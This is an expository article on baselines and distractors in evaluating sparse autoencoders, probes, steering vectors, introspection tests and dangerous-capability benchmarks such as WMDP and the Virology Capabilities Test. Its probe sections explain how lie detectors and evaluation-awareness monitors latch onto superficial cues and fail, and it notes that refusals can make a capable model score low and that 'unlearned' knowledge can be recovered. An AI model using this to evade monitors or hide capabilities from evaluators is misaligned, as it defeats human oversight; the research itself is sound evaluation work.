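Ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature that fires on 70% of matching texts has about a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may be better than they look. Such bad luck is very unlikely to explain the 23. The selection also left out nearly four-fifths of the features, and the result may not hold for those.

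The new texts could also have failed to capture what the activating texts had in common. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that failed to activate a feature with excerpts that did. People rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the feature rather than the texts, though the feature could follow a pattern that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed.

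A known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. In Kurochkin and colleagues' example, a feature for words that start with L does not activate on "Lion" because another feature does. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, even though larger autoencoders tend to get better explanation scores.

### Features from untrained networks

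High explanation scores might also come from the texts and the autoencoder, even if the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on control language models with random parameters. Across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomizing, the explanation scores were in many settings similar to those for trained models.

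A random network still turns different words into different patterns of activity, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on the word "rates". The explanation "the word 'rates'" is then correct, and its high score is justified. Similarly, Jedryszek and Crook mention earlier work in which autoencoders found hundreds of features for single amino acids in a protein model with shuffled parameters.

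A high score can fairly be taken to show that a feature has a simple description, but features of untrained networks often have one too, so the score doesn't show what a model has learned. As evidence of learning, the scores are inflated. Heap and colleagues similarly call them useful but insufficient, and recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

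Paulo and colleagues' results partly support the defence. They used a trained language model but left the autoencoder untrained. Median scores were 55% for fuzzing and 54% for detection, compared with 76% and 74% for a trained autoencoder. Random explanations scored 51% on both. So the tests don't give high scores to every direction in a trained network, but this control can't show whether training the network affected the scores.

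*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. When researchers used five features at a time to predict properties of the text, these partly random autoencoders came within 3–8% of fully trained ones. The test doesn't involve explanations, but the result suggests that partly random autoencoders can do well on other common measures too.

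Harder distractors might better distinguish trained networks from random ones. A feature that follows only the word "rates" would fire on both "heart rates" and "interest rates", while a feature for the financial meaning would fire only on "interest rates". Distractors drawn from random text rarely contain either phrase, so the two features could get the same detection score. If the distractors for the financial feature included "heart rates", a high score would be much better evidence that the feature depends on context, which a random network is less likely to represent than a trained one.

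## Baselines for probes and steering

Researchers train a probe on a network's activity for two sets of texts, one with some property and one without it. The texts without the property, called negative examples, serve as distractors. The probe can use any difference between the two sets, not only the property the researchers have in mind.

### From "the probe works" to "the network represents it"

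The usual argument is that a probe separates A from B, so the network represents A. It relies on three premises:

1. The two sets of texts differ systematically only in A.
2. The probe found the difference in the network's activity and did not memorize the labels during its own training.
3. The activity reveals more about A than simple statistics of the text do.

Suppose researchers want a probe for lying. If the lies in their dataset are all about a company's accounts, and the negative examples are true remarks about the weather, a probe that detects only talk of money will look like a good lie detector.

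Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the share of pairs in which the probe gives the right member the higher score. This is a form of pairwise identification, with chance at 0.5. To see how matching the topics affects AUROC, suppose the activity separates the two topics with a d′ of 3 and lies from truths with a d′ of only 0.5, with independent noise. The best probe for the unmatched texts weights the two cues in proportion to their d′ values, 3 to 0.5. Once the topics match, only the cue that separates lies from truths helps. It contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against noise of √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04, so the effective d′ is 0.08.

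| Test texts | AUROC, probe trained on unmatched topics | AUROC, probe trained on matched topics |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about accounts, truths about weather | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Same topics for lies and truths | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Lies about weather, truths about accounts | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The first probe drops to chance even though the network's activity contains some information about lying. A low score on matched texts therefore shows what that probe learned, but not whether the network represents the property. Researchers have to train a new probe on matched texts to find that out.

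### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the harmless examples came from ordinary collections of instructions and questions. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

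On one set of requests, a probe on the small model Gemma 3 4B was 99.0% accurate on the originals but only 24.4% accurate on harmless rewrites that kept phrasing from the originals. It classified most of these rewrites as harmful. Across three models and four sets of requests, accuracy on the rewrites was between 8% and 37%. On two of the sets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing.

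Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words rather than harmfulness, but their figures are also compatible with the probes having learned something about harmfulness. If the Gemma probe flagged 99% of the harmful requests and 75.6% of their harmless counterparts, its d′ was about 1.6, enough to rank the harmful request higher in about 88% of pairs. The easy negative examples had left its threshold too low. But a probe that misclassified 1% of each kind of request would have a d′ of 4.7, so most of the original separation came from the phrasing.

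Detectors that don't use a trained probe have the same problem. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes one that tracks how the network's uncertainty changes across layers. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.941 against routine harmless prompts and 0.348 against harmless prompts that imitate the structure of harmful ones. The paper therefore treats the signal as a score relative to a chosen set of harmless prompts.

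### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. They asked language models factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone like a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant's answers were true and the character's were false. Most of the probes separated them with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

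But the instructions at the start of the conversation showed which answers were false, because every false answer followed a description of a character. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same description. In a further test, the false answer complied with an instruction and the true one did not. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "[11]" and "(13)". The table gives the AUROC of three published probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

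| How the researchers trained the probe | Different instructions | Same character | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with some true answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

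Scores far below 0.5 suggest that a probe follows a cue that now predicts the wrong label, like the talk of money in the last row of the earlier table. The same-character test also reverses cues, since the true answer is out of character and less likely, so it is harder than a test that only matches the two sets.

The researchers built the new probe's training data to remove these cues, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, though there may be other cues they haven't found. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for specific cues but scored 0.171 with the same character. The researchers also count a role-played falsehood as a lie because it contradicts what the assistant normally says. Someone who thinks an actor isn't lying would not count all of these low scores as failures.

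Negative examples can also be only partly matched to the positive ones. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe for malicious instructions planted on the screen of an AI agent that operates a computer. The probe separated these screens from clean ones with an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.998. It separated screens with harmless overlays in the same positions from clean ones with an AUC of only 0.537, so it did not simply react to anything extra on the screen. But the overlays weren't matched to the attacks in text density or in how much they read like instructions, so the probe might detect any prominent block of commands.

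*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to build a probe for whether a model is being tested. The prompts in each pair had the same task, style and length, but one sounded like an ordinary request and the other like an evaluation, for instance because it mentioned a benchmark. This matching rules out differences in topic, but the probe could still rely on words like "benchmark". *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that such probes may respond to the layout of benchmark questions instead of whether the model is being tested.

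### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorize labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "noun". For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so the probe had to memorize them. Their measure, *selectivity*, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

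A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

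*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on a control task can partly reflect the network being probed, because a network that represents each word's identity clearly makes random tags easier to learn. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the cue they worry a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict when activity copied from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activity from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat them by an average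 of 0.284 AUROC on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen.

Only better negative examples can reveal that the lie detector responds to talk of money. A control task with random tags would not reveal this. Tagging words at random removes the topic cue along with everything else, so the control score would be low and the selectivity high.

### How much comes from the words alone

A text-only baseline is a simple classifier that uses only the words in the text, usually their frequencies. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its probe was right 63.6% of the time when identifying which of ten emotions a text described. Chance was 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, but a classifier using word statistics scored 54.6%. The probe therefore beat chance by about 54 points and the text-only baseline by 9.

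How much a probe outperforms word statistics depends on the property being detected. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 from the network's activity and 0.83 from word statistics, which can't handle phrases such as "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that word statistics also did significantly worse than a probe at recognizing high-stakes conversations. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a gap of 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma. A classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the harmful requests used by Wang and colleagues.

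*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) credits a probe only with the amount by which it beats the stronger of two baselines, one that uses word statistics and one that always gives the most common answer. This rule is sensible for claims about what the network adds. But a probe that fails it might still have found a real representation, since a network can represent something that is also obvious from the words.

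A random direction is a weak baseline for a probe. If the noise is equal in all n dimensions of the activations, a typical random direction captures about 1/√n of the gap between two sets of examples. With 4,096 dimensions and a d′ of 4 along the best direction, a typical random direction has a d′ of about 0.06 and an AUROC of about 0.52. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so researchers have to measure this baseline rather than assume it. Even then, a probe that detects only the topic would easily beat it.

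### Steering scored on two written answers

A probe shows at most that the activity contains a property. Steering tests whether changing the activity changes what the model does. Researchers often make a steering vector from contrastive pairs, which are two answers to the same question, one that shows the behaviour (a⁺) and one that doesn't (a⁻). They average the difference in activity between the two and add the result while the model runs. They may then score the vector on new pairs by how far it shifts the model's preference:

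effect = [log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)] with steering − [log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)] without.

The rejected answer a⁻ is the distractor, and its wording can change the effect a lot. Suppose a flattery vector raises the log-probability of "Your poem is a masterpiece" by 2. It lowers the log-probability of "Your poem is terrible" by 1 but raises that of "Your poem is good, though the ending is weak" by 1, because this answer is also rather kind. The effect is 3 with the first rejected answer and 1 with the second. If the model had no preference before steering, it now picks the flattering answer over the first rejected answer 95% of the time and over the second 73% of the time.

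If researchers report the shift in probability, the starting probability matters too. An effect of 3 in log-odds takes a model from 50% to 95%, a gain of 45 points, but from 1% to only 17%. Answer length also matters, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens and a longer answer has more terms that can change. Many tests avoid this by listing the answers and comparing only the probabilities of their letters, as in the multiple-choice part of *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026). Researchers then have to vary which letter is right, or the vector may partly encode a preference for "A".

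A comparison of two answers also leaves out everything else the model might write. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and steering lowers the flattering answer to 1 in 10,000 and the other to 1 in 100,000. The flattering answer's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 91%, although the model has become less likely to write it.

### Steering scored on free text

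Some results carry over from answer pairs to free text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4 rate the model's replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The simplest vector, the difference between the average activations, did best on most datasets, as it had with answer pairs.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that the direction of the steering effect didn't always carry over to free text. For sycophancy, the average score in free text was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding the vector also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination (making things up), the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. In 12 of 288 sets of replies,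 at least one reply never ended, a failure that can't be seen when the model only chooses between two answers.

### Random vectors and unrelated concepts

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can disrupt the model, so a steering vector needs a baseline of the same length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a steering vector is shorter when the activation differences between its paired prompts point in different directions, because they partly cancel in the average. A random vector of arbitrary length could therefore be much stronger or weaker than the steering vector.

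Steering with random vectors usually has little effect. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them, found little or no effect from random planes in five of six models. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports modest gains from random directions on a few tasks. Because of these exceptions, the baseline is worth running on every task.

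A vector for an unrelated concept is a harder baseline than a random direction. The network hardly uses most random directions, whereas a vector made from real texts is more likely to affect its output. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines how vectors for traits such as openness, which have no explicit link to refusal, can interfere with a model's safety behaviour. If a vector for openness makes a model refuse less, a similar effect from a "refusal" vector is weak evidence that this second vector represents refusal.

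### Plain prompting and AxBench

Researchers can also just ask the model for the behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3/(1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

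which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. For the steering methods, the researchers chose the strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, which avoids the inflation that comes from reporting the best of several outputs.

AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept in text. The table gives averages over two layers of each model. (LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters.)

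| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, so a direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for producing it.

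AxBench's detection scores depend on its negative examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector could learn to tell the two models' writing apart. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that word counts exploit quirks of machine-written text. The test set also includes hard negatives, written by GPT-4o-mini, that use a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept is river banks. These make the test set better than the training data, which has none.

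Later work improved on the weak result for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic explanations of features with tags from question-and-answer forums, such as "baseball". Their features came close to AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting. Prompting scores rose too, perhaps because the new concepts were simpler, which may also explain part of the features' gain. But on the concept rating alone, the features nearly caught up with prompting, which simpler concepts wouldn't fully explain.

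Prompting no longer scores highest in every comparison on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a method that imitates a prompt's effect on the model's internal activity scored 1.120 on one layer of the larger Gemma, against 1.075 for prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found, on a different benchmark, that steering can match or beat prompting for broad behaviours but falls well behind for specific ones.

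Better tuning can also raise a baseline's score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reported 0.914 for LoRA on the smaller Gemma after tuning its learning rate. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.64 for LoRA on that model and at most 0.73 for prompting. A new method that beats the old LoRA score may therefore have beaten only a badly tuned baseline.

Rankings of steering methods also depend on how much loss of quality the scoring rule allows. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested counting only concepts whose steered replies met a minimum rating for relevance and fluency. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 made little difference. Above 1.2, scores dropped sharply, most of all for the methods with the strongest steering effects.

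Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim being tested. Someone who recommends steering as a practical way to control a model has to compare it with prompting. To test the claim that a vector represents baseball, it is better to compare the vector with others of the same length that stand for other concepts. A prompt working better than the vector doesn't count against that claim.

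### Naming the injected concept

Researchers have also used steering vectors to test whether models can report on their own activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models that a "thought" might be injected into their activity, added a concept's vector on some trials, and asked whether they noticed a thought and what it was about. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) puts Claude Opus 4's success rate at around 20%.

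Asking a model to name an injected concept without giving it a list of candidates has no fixed chance level. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two large open models this way with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong names, 75% were "apple". If every concept is injected equally often, a tendency to answer "apple" can't raise the average score above chance, but it would make the model look excellent at recognizing apples. A test with only a few concepts could therefore be misleading if they included words the model often guesses.

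Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a smaller Qwen model a list of nine concepts, including cats, bread, love, fear and programming. They shuffled the list five times and removed the concept vector before asking. The model almost always identified programming and never identified cats or bread. Its internal predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept with the best of 24 prompts, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17, and 1.05 bits with the prompt that described the procedure correctly and explained how introspection might work.

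These results look far better than Lederman and Mahowald's 14%, but the number of options could explain much of the difference. If errors were spread evenly, 1.66 bits would correspond to 76% correct with nine options. With the same sensitivity, a model choosing from 821 options would be right about 18% of the time. The two studies used different models and procedures, so this comparison is rough. How close the options are in meaning should also matter, since choosing among love, affection and tenderness would be much harder than choosing among love, bread and programming.

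Other tests set a simpler task than naming the injected concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) had models pick which of ten words had received the injection, after screening the words so that the models didn't favour certain positions. All three models beat the chance level of 10%. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with a chance level of 50%, and accuracy rose with the difference in strength. Training also helps a lot. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera (2025) fine-tuned models for the task, and the best one identified 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training.

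A model that correctly names an injected concept isn't necessarily introspecting, because injecting a vector for bread makes it more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore concentrates on whether models notice the injection, and checks how often they report one when there was none. Trained chat models almost never made such false reports with the standard prompt. A version of Gemma without that training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

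However, trials without an injection are easy negatives. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model could pass by noticing that something is unusual, without knowing that anyone altered its activity. The researchers added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two, so the original comparison could not show what the models had detected.

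### Matching a description to its text

Some methods describe a network's activity in words. To test a description, researchers can show it to a reader along with a list of texts and ask which text produced the activity. As with brain decoding, a description that conveys only the topic will do well on a short list of random texts, but no better than guessing if all the texts share that topic.

Even with harder texts, the description might come from the text and not from the network's activity. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, the describing model did just as well when given only the original text. A summary of the text is therefore a necessary baseline for any claim that a description reveals what happened inside the network.

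Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of self-knowledge. Researchers used a model's own activity to label whether a remembered fact or a contrary claim in the prompt had more influence, and the model had to predict the label. In one version, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

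## Distractors in tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers test whether their language models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these tests are multiple-choice. Developers use the scores as evidence of whether a model has a hazardous ability, which helps them decide whether to restrict the model or release it without special safeguards.

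Easy distractors and cues in the options make a high score weaker evidence of dangerous knowledge, because a model can get one without that knowledge. Mistaking such a score for knowledge leads to needless restrictions, which mainly burden legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. These flaws don't weaken the evidence from a low score, because a model that does badly even with hints is very unlikely to have the knowledge.

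Distractors that are also correct, errors in the answer key and refusals have the opposite effect. They make a high score more convincing, but a model with a low score may still be dangerous. Suppose a developer clears any model that scores below 22%, the average of a group of experts. A model that knows the answers to 30% of the questions but refuses to answer three in ten of those would score 21% and be cleared. This mistake is hard to undo if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

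In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) say that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work. This fits Anthropic's decision in 2025 to activate stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out a hazard, although it had not shown that there was one.

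### Cues in the WMDP questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024, consists of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Developers use WMDP to look for hazardous knowledge in models, and researchers use it to test *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge.

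People can do well on the 1,273 biology questions without knowing any biology. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) found that the longest option was right in 42% of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 46%, perhaps because it measured length or broke ties differently. Options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time.

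Farrell and colleagues wanted to keep only the questions that a small model, Gemma 2B, could really answer. The model got 44.0% right in the ordinary format. When they asked each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, the model was right every time on only 172 questions, or 13.5%. But without the question text, the model still got 39 of those 172 right in all 24 orders, and 72 right in at least 20.

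Shuffling the options protects against lucky guesses based on position, but not against a steady preference for some kind of option. A rule that always picks the longest option would pass the 24-order test on 42% of the questions, three times as many as Gemma passed. Even a preference unrelated to the answer would pass on about a quarter of the questions. So some of Gemma's 39 passes may reflect lucky preferences, and others real cues in the options. Gemma may also have known enough biology to recognize a true statement. A right answer in any of these cases doesn't show that the model could have answered the question without the options.

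### Scores after unlearning

Even if unlearning removed all of a model's knowledge of biology, the model could score 42% to 46% on WMDP by picking the longest option, instead of the 25% we might expect. Researchers might then conclude that the unlearning had failed.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suspect that this happened in their own experiment. They removed facts about computer security from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained it on other facts from the same field to see whether accuracy would recover. Of the questions they analysed, the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 on which accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the other seven. One of the questions with the largest rises was about what a software setting does, and the answer was practically contained in the setting's name.

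The comparison is between 11 of 21 questions and one of seven. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 9% of the time. Sondej and Yang also had a language model look for patterns after they knew which questions had recovered, so the result is better treated as something to test than as a finding.

Unlearning can also lower a score without removing the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues tested an existing method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which greatly reduced Gemma's score on WMDP. The modified model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. A model that always answers "A" scores about 25% on a balanced test whatever it knows, so part of the drop may have come from the model no longer choosing properly among the options. Farrell and colleagues also cite Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who had recovered a significant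 fraction of the "unlearned" knowledge by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity.

Sondej and Yang found that one of their training objectives strongly prevented the model from writing the hazardous answers but left it able to recognize them among the options. They consider recognizing the answers much less harmful than writing them. But multiple choice tests more strictly than written answers whether the knowledge is gone, as long as the model still handles the format normally.

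### Two repaired versions of WMDP

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering hazardous biology text out of the training data keeps a model from learning that material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Because WMDP contains so many cues to the right answer, they made two new versions of its biology test.

For the first, they showed three larger models the options without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, so the questions had a functional size of about two options instead of four. One of the models was Llama 3.3, which is unlikely to have memorized the answers because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP was released. All three models were right on 405 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions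 because models could answer them using shortcuts, and kept the other 868.

By subtraction, the three models got between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right when given only the options. That is close to chance, partly because the researchers had removed the questions these models got right.

For the second version, they left the options out of the prompt. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four options, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its answer. The model therefore can't compare the options, but the distractors still affect the score, and random guessing would still score 25%. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "All of the above", which left 1,076.

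| Model | All questions | The 405 with shortcuts | The other 868 | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strongly filtered training data | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | about chance |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

O'Brien and colleagues say the large gap between the 405 questions and the rest confirms that WMDP contains exploitable patterns. But the filtering results suggest that biology knowledge matters on the 405 too. The strong filter removed 50% of the model's above-chance score on those questions and 47% on the others. A weaker filter removed 34% and 51%. If the model had relied only on cues like length, filtering out biology text should have made little difference on the 405. On many of them, a model that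 knows some biology can probably recognize the true statement, so a test without them misses some real knowledge.

Whether a test shows the answer options can change which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the 868 multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave lower scores when the options weren't shown. They report results for both versions and found that combining the two methods held up best across their attacks.

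The versions also gave different results for one of those attacks, in which the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it answer correctly. The attack worked surprisingly well on filtered models in multiple choice but failed when the options weren't shown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that the filtered models had the hazardous knowledge all along.

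The version without visible options can make a score too low, because it measures the probability of one particular wording, and a model may know a fact but give a different wording a higher probability. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by 9 points on the 868 questions but only matches it when the options aren't shown. Concluding from the second result that Gemma knows no more biology would be risky. A claim that a model lacks the knowledge is much safer if the model scores near chance on both versions.

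Even then, the model may be able to help someone who has the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues had a model generate another 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts and told it to avoid making the right answer the longest. The filtered models did well on these when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. A low score without the abstract is therefore not very reassuring if the worry is about a model with a search tool.

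### Selecting every correct statement

The *Virology Capabilities Test* uses a format that makes answers much harder to guess. SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions about problems they had encountered in the laboratory. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and the organizers removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

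Testers can use the questions in several formats, but SecureBio recommends one in which the test-taker sees four to ten statements and gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A question with n statements has 2ⁿ − 1 possible answers if the test-taker must select at least one. The chance level is therefore 1/15, or 6.7%, with four statements and 1/1,023, or 0.1%, with ten.

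Small mistakes also lower scores sharply in this format. If a test-taker judges each of n statements correctly with probability a, and the judgements are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is aⁿ.

| Accuracy on each statement | 4 statements | 6 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
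| 95% | 81% | 74% | 60% |

SecureBio's virologists averaged 22.1%, and the best model in its 2025 results, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. If every question had six statements and each were judged independently, these scores would correspond to judging 78% and 87% of the statements correctly. In practice the judgements are related, because someone who understands the problem will probably get most of the statements right. Even so, "twice as good as experts" partly reflects the all-or-nothing scoring rule. Whether that rule is fair depends on the task. It is realistic if one piece of bad advice ruins an experiment.

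Errors in the answer key also lower scores more than in an ordinary multiple-choice test. If the key were wrong about 2% of statements, a perfect test-taker would get only 89% of six-statement questions right. So a low score on this test is less reassuring, and a high one more impressive. According to Ho and Berg, models find the format harder than choosing a single option or writing a free answer that an examiner marks against a rubric. Showing the options usually makes a question easier, but here, although the statements give the model something to recognize, it has to judge every one of them.

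### Did the experts and the models face the same task?

SecureBio gave each virologist only questions in the areas where they said they were most competent, while o3's score of 43.8% covers the whole test. This matching should have helped the experts, unless they overrated themselves. SecureBio also made a fairer comparison, between o3 and each virologist on that person's own questions. This favours the model even more clearly, with o3 doing better than 94% of the virologists.

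Other conditions made the task harder for the experts. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. Virologists usually solve such problems by asking colleagues. The virologist who wrote the SecureBio post remembers doing so often during a PhD. The experts' score of 22.1% therefore measures virologists working alone and probably understates what a laboratory could do.

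SecureBio's question selection may have lowered the experts' scores too. Filtering with people, as with language models, tends to penalize test-takers who resemble the filter. Here the filter was non-experts using web searches, and the experts could also search the web. The experts may therefore have lost more than the models did, although their training makes them quite different from the non-experts.

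The answer key, which represents the consensus of a few virologists, raises a bigger doubt. SecureBio interprets the results as showing that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus, and that models are good at it because they have learned from so many experts' writing. It also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. Some of the experts' "wrong" answers may also be defensible, which would make their score too low. Errors in the key would lower the models' scores too, but by less if the models are better at predicting what most virologists would say.

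The comparison supports the claim that o3 agrees with the consensus on practical virology more often than a typical virologist working alone for half an hour. It is much weaker evidence that o3 could replace an experienced laboratory team. A developer who uses 22% as the threshold for danger needs a separate argument for that threshold.

### How developers used the tests in 2026

Ho and Berg judged that by June 2025, WMDP and the parts of LAB-Bench (a set of practical biology questions) that developers commonly use were largely saturated, so these older tests had little room left to measure progress. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models and found that scores on the WMDP biology questions levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the benchmark.

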